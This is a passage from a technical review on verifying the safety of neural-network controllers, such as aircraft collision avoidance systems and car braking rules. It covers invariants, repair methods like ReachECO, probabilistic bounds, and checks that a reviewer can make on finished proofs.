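In a critical state, the controller must choose an acceleration large enough to pass the intruder on one side or small enough to pass it on the other. Both limits follow from the equations of motion but are non-linear functions of the state. Genin and colleagues divided the states into a grid and replaced the limits with cautious constants in each cell. A solver then checked whether the network's acceleration meets one of the two limits throughout each cell.

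The grid had 23.2 million cubes in three variables: relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. Only 185,000 cubes, or 0.8%, were critical and needed checking. The solver proved only 21,400 of these safe, or 11.6%.

Most of the failures were real. In over 90% of the remaining cubes, Genin and colleagues found a state that leads to a collision if the intruder manoeuvres cleverly enough. The cautious constants can therefore explain at most a tenth of the failures, and a finer grid would not have made the proof succeed. The network had not learned to avoid an intruder that is trying to collide with it.

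In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% entered a critical cube. This also helps explain how training can produce such a controller, because the controller gets little practice in the rare states where its choice matters. The 9.9% depends on which encounters were sampled, so it is not evidence of safety.

### Finding the invariant

All these methods shift the difficulty to finding an invariant, which can then be checked over a single control step. In principle, every safe closed loop has an invariant, because the set of all states it reaches from the starting region meets the three conditions. But that set may have no manageable description, and because safety over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general, no algorithm can find a usable invariant in every case.

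Control theory supplies invariants for problems in which a safe manoeuvre is known and its outcome can be calculated. For cars and trains, the manoeuvre is braking to a stop. A train at 20 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres, so one invariant is the set of states in which the remaining track is at least as long as the stopping distance. Before accelerating at 0.5 for another second, the train needs enough track for that second and for stopping afterwards,

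20.25 + 20.5²/2 ≈ 230 metres.

For vertical collision avoidance, the manoeuvre is a climb or descent at a fixed acceleration, and Jeannin and colleagues derive their invariant from the resulting curves. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert point to published envelopes in several other areas. In all these areas, the physics is simple enough that most of the hard work is done before anyone examines the network.

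Some of this work can be automated. *CESAR* (2023) describes a tool that takes a model with the conditions left blank and fills them in. In its train example, the tool has to work out that braking is always permitted and that accelerating requires a minimum distance to the end of the track. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) asks a language model to propose a simple strategy that stays safe through infinitely many repetitions, and further steps turn that strategy into formal constraints. If a theorem prover checks the final result, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make an unsafe system look safe.

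When no manoeuvre is known, the alternatives are to train a certificate or compute an invariant numerically. Julian and Kochenderfer's search reached a fixed point, which is an invariant made of cells. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) encloses the largest possible invariant between a smaller and a larger approximation, for vehicles whose physics is partly modelled by a neural network. For each part of the state space, the method must determine whether any of infinitely many available commands keeps the vehicle inside. Because its bounds on the next state are linear in the command, finitely many flat boundaries divide the commands into groups. All commands in a group give the same answer, so testing one from each group is enough. Like a control barrier function, the result shows what some controller could achieve,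 so the learned controller must still be checked separately.

These numerical methods reintroduce computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, which a formula from control theory avoids. If they all fail, the outcome is inconclusive, and only claims over a finite time horizon are still possible.

A good invariant does not help if the controller is unsafe. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that are safe for all time. ACAS Xu is also unsafe. Bak and Tran found collisions that start from permitted initial states, so no invariant can contain their whole starting region and exclude every collision.

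## What to do with starting states that remain unproved

A proof attempt often succeeds for most of the starting region and fails for the rest. Clavière and colleagues, for example, left 9.7% of their ACAS Xu region unproved. How a developer should handle an unproved cell depends on why its proof failed.

### Why a cell stays unproved

A cell may remain unproved because the controller causes a collision that a better controller would avoid. The cell may instead be safe, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Or it may contain a state from which no controller could avoid a collision.

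All three cases occur in the two-car example if the rear car can brake at most at 8 metres per second squared. At full braking, the gap shrinks by another w²/16 metres before the closing speed w reaches zero.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | With the braking rule | With full braking | Reason the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | collision in the first second | collision, because it needs 5.06 m | no controller can help |
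| 5.5 | 9 | collision in the second second | 0.44 m to spare | the controller is at fault |
| 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | no collision | no collision | loose bounds |

In the last row, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.4 metres on the gap after two seconds, although the smallest real gap is 0.92 metres.

Simulation takes less computation than the other tests, so it makes sense to start there. If a run from the cell ends in a collision, the cell is unsafe and tighter bounds cannot prove it safe. Genin and colleagues searched their unproved cubes for collisions and found at least one in over 90% of the cubes.

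If no run collides, the next step is to tighten the bounds or split the cell. For the cell in the last row, linear bounds in the original p and w give exactly 0.92 metres. If repeated splitting leaves an ever smaller piece unproved, that piece is a good place to look for a collision the first runs missed.

### Collisions that no controller could avoid

After a collision is found in simulation, it remains to determine whether any controller could have prevented it. Kresse and colleagues define the *losing set* as the states from which no choice of commands avoids a collision indefinitely. The backward reachable set of a particular controller instead contains the states from which that controller's own commands lead to a collision.

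The calculation starts with the collision states and works backwards. It adds a cell to the losing set if, for every available command, all the states the vehicle could reach in one step are already in the set. Because the method over-approximates those next states, it may miss some losing cells, but every cell it adds is losing.

A formula can sometimes identify the losing states. For the two cars, these are the states in which the stopping distance w²/16 is at least as long as the gap. For aircraft, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out the regions in which the system can safely issue each advisory, then used Reluplex to check whether a network ever issues an advisory outside that advisory's region.

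The ACAS Xu region of Clavière and colleagues contains at least one losing state. In their model, the intruder appears 8,000 feet away, and the first advisory takes effect one second later. If the intruder is dead ahead and flying straight at the ownship, the aircraft are 6,700 feet apart by then. If the ownship then holds a strong turn, they pass each other about 5.2 seconds later, when the ownship has moved about 490 feet sideways. The claim requires 500 feet, and no other sequence of the five advisories moves the ownship further sideways in that time. So no sound method can prove a cell containing this state, whatever networks steer the aircraft.

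The two aircraft approach each other more slowly from other directions, which leaves more time to turn. Losing states therefore probably make up only a small part of the 9.7%.

### Narrowing the claim

If a state is losing, the developer has to exclude it from the claim or change the vehicle. In the head-on encounter, a sensor that detected the intruder at 8,200 feet would be enough, because the same turn would then keep the aircraft about 514 feet apart.

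If a proof excludes some starting states, someone has to make sure that the vehicle never starts in them. A cruise control system can be designed not to switch on if the car is closing in too fast on the car ahead. Bak and Tran's proof covers ownship speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second, a minimum that a pilot could keep to. But nobody can prevent intruders from approaching from the front left, where Clavière and colleagues had some of their worst results.

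The excluded region also needs a simple description. A manual cannot list a million scattered cells, so the developer has to draw a boundary around them and exclude the proved cells inside it too. Excluding the front left and front right would also exclude the roughly 75% of starting states there that were proved safe.

The system may not start in an excluded cell, but a trajectory from a proved cell may pass through one later, because the proof covers the whole trajectory.

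### Keeping part of the lookup table

A second controller can take over where the first is unproved. For ACAS Xu, one candidate is the lookup table that the networks replaced. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) propose a hybrid that uses networks for most encounters and keeps a small part of the table as a "safety net". They build it as follows:

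1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box, and use verification tools to list those that the network can give anywhere in the box.
3. Mark the box as failed if the network can give an advisory that is not on the table's list.
4. Store the failed boxes on the aircraft, with the matching part of the table. Every second, the system checks whether the encounter is in a failed box. If it is, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

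Covering all five inputs would take about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft at equal altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. For one of their new networks, the fast over-approximating tool DeepPoly took 15 minutes, and two exact tools needed another 48 hours for the boxes DeepPoly could not settle. The failed boxes took up only 4.1 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. For the networks from the Reluplex study, they took up 974 kilobytes, or about 40,000 boxes.

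The fixed speeds are a serious limitation. Damour and colleagues justify them by arguing that slower aircraft usually lead to similar advisories, but a proof must cover every case.

Agreement with the table doesn't rule out collisions either. In 13% of the boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the network is allowed to give any of them. If a box allows both strong left and strong right, the network could alternate between the two in a way the table never would. The table itself may also be unsafe. Damour and colleagues treat it as the specification because it belongs to an aviation standard, and they leave reachability analysis of the whole system to later work.

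### What a proof must show about switching

Switching between the network and a back-up controller creates a new closed loop. A proof for the network alone no longer applies to a trajectory that enters a cell where the back-up takes over. The back-up's own proof covers only trajectories that begin in its set of starting states, and the network may hand over control in a state outside that set.

One solution is to repeat the reachability analysis with the switching rule as part of the controller. Another is to take an invariant S that proves the back-up safe, and add a monitor that checks each of the network's commands before the vehicle carries it out. The monitor allows a command only if it would keep the vehicle in S without a collision on the way, and otherwise uses the back-up's command. The combination is then safe for all time without a proof about the network.

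For the two cars, S is the set of states with a positive gap and 0 ≤ w ≤ p. The first controller is the weak one, with a tenth of the original strength, and the back-up is the original rule.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Weak controller's braking | Least braking that keeps the cars in S | Braking used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.73 | 5.67 | 7.34 (back-up) |
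| 2 | 4.57 | 2.06 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 1.95 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 1.43 (back-up) |

On its own, the weak controller causes a collision in the third second. With the monitor, it never does.

The monitor has to intervene while there is still room to brake. If it waited until the gap fell below 5 metres, it would first intervene after two seconds, at a gap of 1.27 metres and a closing speed of 8.67 metres per second. Full braking would then need 4.7 metres, which is more than the remaining gap. If commands take effect a second late, as in Clavière and colleagues' model, the monitor has to check a second further ahead.

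The drawback of this approach is that the monitor and the back-up have to work throughout the vehicle's life. The monitor needs an accurate reading of the state and has to finish its check in time. Someone also has to find S, which may be as difficult as it was for the proof by induction.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can also add the failing states to the training data, with better commands, and retrain the network. This requires no extra equipment on the vehicle, but it can change the controller's behaviour everywhere, because every weight affects the output in many states. Even in the one-node braking rule, changing the factor 0.2 to make the car brake harder at short gaps also changes its braking at long ones. Developers have to redo the whole proof, because the new network may fail in cells that the old one passed.

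Kresse and colleagues measured these side effects on an adaptive cruise control problem similar to the two cars. They retrained controllers on failing states, together with 100,000 safe examples of the old behaviour, and repeated this until verification succeeded, which it did every time. The new command differed from the old one in 48% of states for ordinary ReLU networks and in 97% for a simpler kind of controller, though many of these changes were small. The ReLU networks took about half an hour on average, and the simpler controllers took 25 seconds.

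Those runs had an important advantage, because the losing set was known and full braking was always a correct command outside it. In another experiment, the training used only the requirement that the gap stay positive. Each of five networks received 200,000 more steps of trial-and-error training, with a reward for keeping its distance. None avoided every collision in later tests, and some performed much worse at their original task. Kresse and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that retraining on counterexamples may never end.

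### Accepting a bounded violation

If training cannot remove every violation, it may at least limit how serious they are. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, train a network to steer a robot of any polygonal shape around obstacles. The network first learns from recorded safe trajectories. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Divide the robot's safe states into cells and bound where the network can take the robot from each cell.
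2. Measure how far these bounds overlap the obstacles.
3. Retrain the network with a penalty for the overlap, and split or merge cells where that helps.

If some overlap remains at the end, its size is a worst-case bound on the violation. The overlap also determines which cells to split, so cells far from any obstacle stay large. Unlike many other ways of training a safe controller, the method does not need training examples near every obstacle.

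Whether a bounded violation is acceptable depends on what the unsafe set represents. The 500-foot circle for ACAS Xu includes a safety margin, so a guarantee that the aircraft never come closer than 485 feet would be almost as useful as the original claim. A bound that lets a robot overlap a wall by five centimetres still allows a collision, and the depth of the overlap does not determine how hard the robot hits. The calculation also starts from safe states, so it doesn't bound what the robot does after entering an obstacle.

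### Accepting a bounded probability of collision

Some proofs fail because of events that are possible but very unlikely, such as a pilot doing the opposite of every advisory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, by Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), replaces the verdict "unproved" with an upper bound on the probability of a collision from each cell. (The first author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

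They applied the method to VerticalCAS, with random accelerations for both aircraft. Each second the intruder accelerates up, down or not at all, with equal probability. The ownship responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, to represent a delay. It also accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after any advisory except "clear of conflict".

A verification tool first lists every advisory that the network can give in each cell. Cells that contain a collision get a probability of 1. For every other cell c, the bound is

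P(c) = max over advisories a of [ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′) ],

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and the inner maximum covers all cells c′ that the aircraft could be in a second later under that combination.

Suppose an advisory has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the most dangerous cells they can lead to have collision bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. The bound for this advisory is

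0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.073.

If the network could also give a second advisory in this cell, with a bound of 0.04, the cell's bound would still be 0.073. The calculation repeats this for all cells until the values stop changing.

The formula always uses the worst advisory and the worst next cell, so its result can't be too low but can be far too high. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell whenever the bounds of its possible next cells differ by more than a threshold. The table shows the effect in a simplified version where the intruder descends at a fixed 90 feet per second. The bound shown is the highest for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

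| Cells | Time (s) | Bound on the probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 | 1 |
| 690,000 | 218 | 1 |
| 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The last row also includes splits of cells where different advisories lead to very different bounds. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave an upper bound of 0.0605 on the probability of collision. In the worst case, both aircraft descend quickly and the intruder is about 660 feet below. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. These bounds were close to the collision rates in simulations, so most of the remaining risk probably comes from the assumed accelerations and the controller rather than from loose bounds.

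This bound holds for every starting state separately, whereas the bound of 3/n from random test runs covers only the average over randomly drawn encounters, so some combinations of speeds and altitudes could have a higher collision probability. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities. The model draws the pilot's response independently every second, so the chance of five wrong responses in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, but a real pilot who has misunderstood an advisory may well keep making the same mistake. A collision probability of up to 6% per encounter is also far too high to certify an aircraft, although the assumption that pilots do the opposite of what they are told a fifth of the time is pessimistic.

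### Repairing only the cells that need it

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, changes the controller's commands in a few cells and leaves the others unchanged. It works for controllers that give a single command throughout each cell. The researchers used "differentiable weightless controllers", which learn much like neural networks but become digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The circuits' inputs are already rounded, so quantisation is part of the design.

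Preventing a collision often requires changing a command earlier than the last one before impact. With the weak braking rule, the cars start at (20, 10), reach (10.3, 9.4) and then (1.27, 8.67), and collide in the next second. Full braking at (1.27, 8.67) does not prevent the collision, but full braking one second earlier, at (10.3, 9.4), would have led to (4.9, 1.4), which is safe. The command to change is therefore the one at (10.3, 9.4).

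ReachECO searches for that point automatically:

1. It bounds the reachable set step by step, until a box of states could collide during the next step or enter a known losing cell.
2. It tries other commands for that box. A command is acceptable if it avoids both dangers.
3. If no command works, it goes back to the box that led there and looks for a command that is safe for two steps. From every box that the first command can lead to, there must be an acceptable second command. If that fails too, it goes back another step and looks three steps ahead, and so on. It also adds cells to the losing set if it can show that every command fails there.
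4. When it finds safe commands, it records all of them as a *constraint* on the controller instead of choosing one immediately.
5. A solver then looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the constraints, with as little change to the original controller as possible.
6. ReachECO changes those cells and repeats the reachability analysis from the first step that the changes could affect.

The constraints can conflict. Suppose two paths toward an obstacle end in the same cell, but the robot has to turn left if it took one and right if it took the other. The controller can give only one command in that cell, so ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints back to an earlier step, where the two paths may still be in different cells.

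The procedure stops when it has proved the repaired controller safe up to the time limit, or for all time if the reachable set stops growing. If it gets back to the starting states and still finds no solution, it returns "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound and always terminates. They also prove a limited form of completeness. If some choice of commands for the same cells would pass the verifier, ReachECO finds one, provided that it tries every command and its solver has enough time. They call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". In practice ReachECO tries only a few commands, so a repair may exist even when the result is "unknown".

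The finished repair is a small extra circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output, so the vehicle needs no monitor or separate back-up controller.

### Three repaired controllers

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three problems.

| Problem | State variables | Controllers | Time for repair and proof | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 | 5 | 19 s on average | 12.6% of states |
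| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car2D, a car avoiding two obstacles | 4 | 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

The five cruise controllers were the most dangerous before the repair, colliding in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs each. After it, ReachECO proved all five safe for all time from about 96% of the states in which a collision is avoidable, for gaps of up to 100 metres. They also scored better on the training objective than before. For gaps of up to 30 metres, the average time fell from 163 seconds to 29 when ReachECO identified losing cells as it ran, and to 3 when it was given the exact losing set at the start, because it then never has to check more than one step ahead.

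The docking problem extends an ARCH benchmark that, according to Kresse and colleagues, no tool in the 2025 comparison could prove for the full starting set. ReachECO used a larger range of starting positions and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps. However, its controllers were different, and their constant commands make the bounds much easier to compute. The second controller passed without repair. The third violated the speed limit in about a quarter of its test runs from the starting region, but repairing it required changing less than a thousandth of a percent of the cells.

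A simpler repair would change every safe cell from which the controller could break the speed limit, even if the spacecraft never reaches it. Kresse and colleagues estimate that the extra circuit for the third controller would then need about 120,000 small lookup tables instead of 6,400.

The Car2D controller passed all 1,000 test runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third control step. ReachECO considered 1,358 repairs that look one step ahead, 88 that look two steps ahead and 7 that look three, then changed 39 cells. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original controller may cause rare collisions there that the tests missed, since 1,000 clean runs only show that the collision rate is probably below 0.3%. Or it may have been safe, and the analysis used bounds too loose to prove it. Kresse and colleagues don't determine which explanation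 is right. The repaired controller is proved safe either way, but if the original was already safe, ReachECO changed commands that were not dangerous.

The method has been tested only on examples with at most four state variables, whereas ACAS Xu has five plus the previous advisory. An ordinary ReLU network would also have to round its inputs before ReachECO could repair it, and the proof would then apply only to the rounded controller. The search takes much more computation when the decisive command comes many steps before the collision. For cruise control with gaps of up to 100 metres, ReachECO had to search at least 11 steps ahead, which was too far with 11 possible commands at each step. It succeeded without knowing the losing set only because it had to try just one alternative, full braking. For two aircraft, the right alternative could be a turn in either direction.

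## Checking what a finished proof covers

A verifier may report every cell of the starting region as safe after enough splitting, retraining or repair. Someone else, such as a certification authority, must then decide whether to rely on that result. The calculation may have skipped some states, or it may describe a different controller or vehicle from the one that will be used. A reviewer can find many of these faults without repeating the whole proof.

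### Do the cells cover the whole region?

Simple multiplication can reveal starting states that a proof doesn't cover. Clavière and colleagues divide a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet into 629 arcs of 80 feet. The arcs total 50,320 feet, enough to cover the circumference of 50,265 feet, but 628 arcs would have left a gap of 25 feet. The inward headings at any one point span π, or about 3.1416 radians. This half-circle of headings turns by 0.01 radians from one end of an arc to the other, so the cells for each arc must span at least 3.1516 radians. The study's 316 ranges of 0.01 radians span 3.16 radians, while 315 would have been too few.

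Angles need extra care because π and −π are the same direction. Cells that run from −3.14 to 3.14 miss a wedge of about 0.003 radians directly behind the ownship, which is 194 feet wide at a distance of 60,760 feet. The calculation can also go wrong at this boundary. A set of encounters with directions from 179 to 181 degrees should enter the network as two ranges, 179 to 180 and −180 to −179. A tool that uses the full range from −180 to 180 instead is still sound, but its bounds will be loose, while one that keeps only one of the two ranges misses half of the encounters.

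Looking up the cells of randomly drawn starting states will reveal a large gap, but it can easily miss this wedge, which contains only about one direction in 2,000. Comparing the cells' edges is more reliable. Each cell's upper edge must be at or beyond the next cell's lower edge, and the last cell must meet the first. Every cell also needs a recorded result. If a run crashed or reached its time limit, its cell is unproved, and a script that only counts reported violations will miss it.

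### Does the proof exclude collisions between checks?

If a proof examines the distance between two aircraft only every T seconds, a limit V on their closing speed can cover the time in between. No moment is more than T/2 from a check, so aircraft that are at least

r + VT/2

apart at every check are never closer than r. The separation that Julian and Kochenderfer proved for HorizontalCAS was large enough for this argument. In the proof by Bak and Tran, the aircraft can close at 2,400 feet per second, so they would have to be 1,700 feet apart at every check, but the proof guarantees only 500. Repeating the search with a 1,700-foot collision circle would settle the matter if it succeeded. That circle has more than eleven times the area, however, and the search might find paths into it. A reviewer can also replay the closest encounters with a much finer time step and look for a collision that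 the checks missed.

A proof may also stop following an encounter too early. Clavière and colleagues stop following a set of encounters once it lies outside the 8,000-foot circle at the end of a control period. If the intruder later comes back, that counts as a new encounter, and the proof covers it only if the last advisory was "clear of conflict".

### Is the proved controller the one that will run?

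A controller includes more than its networks. The ACAS Xu software converts positions into a distance and angles, rescales them, selects a network and picks the advisory with the lowest score. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS pick the one with the highest. If someone sets up the verifier with the wrong convention, it analyses a controller that always chooses the worst advisory. A reviewer can expose most errors of this kind by running the aircraft's own software on a few recorded encounters and checking that each advisory is among those the verifier computed as possible in that cell.

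Two different controllers can also share a name. The VerticalCAS networks in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof have 125 hidden nodes each, while those that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked have 270. This difference may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

Researchers sometimes change a controller to make it easier to verify. Bak and Tran round the controller's inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer trained the HorizontalCAS networks on Cartesian coordinates because using distance and angle instead would have led to loose bounds. A proof for the changed controller is a reason to install that version. Bak and Tran suggest that certifiers may prefer a rounded controller, because it behaves like a large lookup table and usually performs only slightly worse than the original.

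### Does the arithmetic account for rounding errors?

Computers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round each result to fit. Proofs that a verification method is sound often assume exact arithmetic instead.

Suppose the two-car controller adds 268,435,456 (2²⁸) to its braking command in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. With exact arithmetic this changes nothing, and the cars never collide. But consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 32 apart, so adding any command below 16 has no effect, and the subtraction leaves zero. The rear car never brakes, and from a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the cars collide after two seconds. A verifier that calculates with 64-bit numbers would certify this controller as safe, because 64-bit numbers are precise enough to preserve the command.

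Training is unlikely to produce such weights by accident. But every network has smaller rounding errors, which can matter if a proof succeeds by a narrow margin. Bak and Tran report that verification algorithms for single evaluations can lose soundness through floating-point errors. They consider their own method immune because it only runs the network. Their argument covers the network, but the search also uses linear programming to decide which rounded states a set overlaps, and the soundness theorem assumes the answers are exact. If the solver wrongly finds no overlap, the search drops a state that may lead to a collision. Bak and Tran take their test points from the middle of sets because of numerical problems at the edges.

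To stay sound, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and add a margin for the controller's own rounding. If the controller ever produces an output outside the verifier's bounds, the arithmetic or the model is wrong. A proved separation of 1,046 feet leaves far more room for numerical error than one of 501 feet.

### Which speeds and manoeuvres does the proof allow?

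A proof may assume that aircraft behave more predictably than the controller's designers assumed. Julian and Kochenderfer give both sets of assumptions for their systems, with accelerations in feet per second squared and turn rates in degrees per second.

| Quantity | Assumed in the design | Assumed in the basic proof |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, ownship acceleration under "clear of conflict" | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 to 3 |
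| VerticalCAS, ownship acceleration under a first climb advisory | 8.33 to 16.2 | 12.2 |
| VerticalCAS, intruder acceleration | about −4 to 4 | 0 |
| HorizontalCAS, ownship turn rate under "clear of conflict" | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 |
| HorizontalCAS, ownship turn rate in a strong turn | 2 to 4 | 3.5 |
| HorizontalCAS, intruder turn rate | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The design balances the probability of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts, so it can allow for unlikely manoeuvres. A proof has to rule out every collision that is possible under its assumptions, however unlikely, so it usually needs narrower assumptions than the design does.

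The largest tolerance proved for VerticalCAS is 5 feet per second squared. It covers the design's full range of accelerations for climb and descent advisories, but under "clear of conflict" it covers only ±8 feet per second squared, short of the full range. For HorizontalCAS, the tolerance is far smaller than the design range, even for the retrained networks.

The advisory "Clear of conflict" normally leaves the pilot free to manoeuvre, but most of the proofs for turning systems treat it as a command to fly straight. A reviewer can compare recorded flights with the limits in the proof. The proof does not cover any flight that exceeds them.

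### Does the proof include sensor errors and delays?

If a proof uses the true state as the controller's input, it assumes perfect sensors. Rounding the input does not remove this assumption. Bak and Tran used a grid of 250-foot squares for their safety proof. On that grid, an error of 100 feet in each coordinate can move 96% of positions into a neighbouring square, where the network may give a different advisory.

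Simulations with added noise do not replace a proof that accounts for noise. Bak and Tran cite an earlier study that simulated the ACAS Xu networks with sensing and control errors and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. They point out that the simulations could not show whether the errors or the system itself caused the near collisions.

A proof for one delay does not cover shorter delays, because an advisory that takes effect earlier leads to different states and possibly different later advisories. Clavière and colleagues' proof, for example, covers only a one-second delay, while Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of a slow pilot covers every whole number of seconds up to its limit.

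### The main studies side by side

The table shows how much the claims differ. Speeds are in feet per second, with the ownship's first.

| Study | Starting states | Speeds | Times checked | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | 40 s before horizontal separation is lost, or at the edge of the altitude range | vertical: up to 42; 0 | every second, no time limit | 9 networks | safe, at least 390 ft apart |
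| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 80 s before vertical separation is lost, or at the edge of sensor range | 200; 185 | every second, no time limit | 40 networks | safe, at least 1,046 ft apart |
| Clavière and colleagues | 8,000-ft circle, inward headings | 700; 600 | every instant for 20 s | 5 ACAS Xu networks | 90.3% proved |
| Bak and Tran, fast ownship | beyond 60,760 ft | 1,000 to 1,200; 0 to 1,200 | every second, no time limit | ACAS Xu with rounded inputs | safe |
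| Bak and Tran, all speeds | beyond 60,760 ft | 100 to 1,200; 0 to 1,200 | every second, no time limit | original ACAS Xu networks | real collisions found |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ten strips of 10,000 by 400 ft | one pair for each strip | nnenum: every 2 s | 5 ACAS Xu networks | all ten reported safe |
| Teuber and colleagues | every state in an invariant | vertical: up to 100; 0 | every instant, no time limit | 8 VerticalCAS networks, each on its own | 2 safe, 6 unsafe |

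### Why a proved share of 90% is not 90% of encounters

The 90.3% in the table measures volume. It gives equal weight to every original cell, as if intruders were equally likely to appear at every position and with every inward heading. If fᵢ is the fraction of real encounters that begin in part i of the region, and cᵢ is the proved share of those encounters, then the share of real encounters that the proof covers is

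f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ.

For example, suppose the proof covers 75% of the states in a difficult part that makes up two fifths of the region, and 100% of the states in the rest. It then covers 90% of the region by volume. But if four fifths of real encounters begin in the difficult part, spread evenly within it, the proof covers only 80% of encounters.

The circle of starting positions in Clavière and colleagues' study gives too much weight to intruders from behind. An intruder directly behind the ownship, flying at 600 feet per second, cannot catch it at 700, even by heading straight for it. The same geometry, applied to every position and heading, shows that the aircraft are already moving apart in about 31% of the starting region. If the analysis proved all of these states safe, it proved about 86% of the remaining states safe, in which the aircraft are approaching each other.

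More traffic also comes from ahead, because the ownship is flying towards it. If intruders were spread evenly over the sky and flew equally often in every direction, about 90% of those the study includes would enter through the front half of the circle. The formula gives that half a weight of only 50%. If all the unproved states are in the front half, so that its proved share is 80.6%, weighting the two halves by traffic gives an overall share of about 82.5%.

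Real traffic follows routes and altitude rules, so a proof that covers 90% of starting states could cover almost any share of real encounters. Estimating that share realistically requires a model based on recorded flights.

### When the controller reads camera images

A controller that reads images has many more inputs than ACAS Xu. Even an image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128, and it is hard to specify which combinations of pixel values look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, train a second network to stand in for the camera. (The first author is again Sydney Katz.)

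Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its wing. The state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule, −0.74p − 0.44θ, turns the estimates into a steering angle. The proof takes five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
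2. Train a *generator*, a network that produces an image from p, θ and two extra numbers. A second network learns to tell its images from the simulator's, and the generator learns to fool it. The extra numbers represent other variations, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. Train a simpler ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools cannot handle the original.
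4. Connect the simpler generator to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs.
5. Divide the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells and bound the steering angle in each cell, for all permitted values of the extra numbers. Then search the cells as for VerticalCAS.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere within the runway's edges with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

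The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how well these represent the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. This measure revealed that another version of the generator had failed to learn the dashes of the centre line.

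Even the better generator rarely reproduces a training image exactly, so the proof does not strictly cover the training images either. The proof would cover training images within a distance r of a generated image if the verifier also allowed every pixel change up to that distance. Katz and colleagues leave this to future work. Images taken in other weather or at another time of day may be much further from any generated image.

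They also narrowed the set of images after seeing the first verification results. The generator often produced unrealistic images when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible pairs. The distances to the training images hardly changed, which supports the decision. A reviewer should ask for such evidence whenever someone removes inputs that caused trouble.

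Real photographs provide a direct test of what the proof covers. For an image taken at a known position and heading, the controller's steering angle should lie within the range that the proof used for the cell containing that position and heading. If it doesn't, the proof does not cover the real camera.

### Covering the data is a different claim

In certification documents, "coverage" often refers to training or test data, which should represent the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examined this for simulated encounters with the horizontal and vertical systems, using 1.97 million rows of data.

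They divided the range of most variables into 100 bins, counted how many bins contained data, and compared the data with a target distribution. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P log(P/Q),

where P is a bin's share of the target and Q its share of the data. If the target has half the encounters in each of two bins, and the data has 90% in one and 10% in the other, both bins contain data but D is 0.51. Stefani and colleagues rate anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure.

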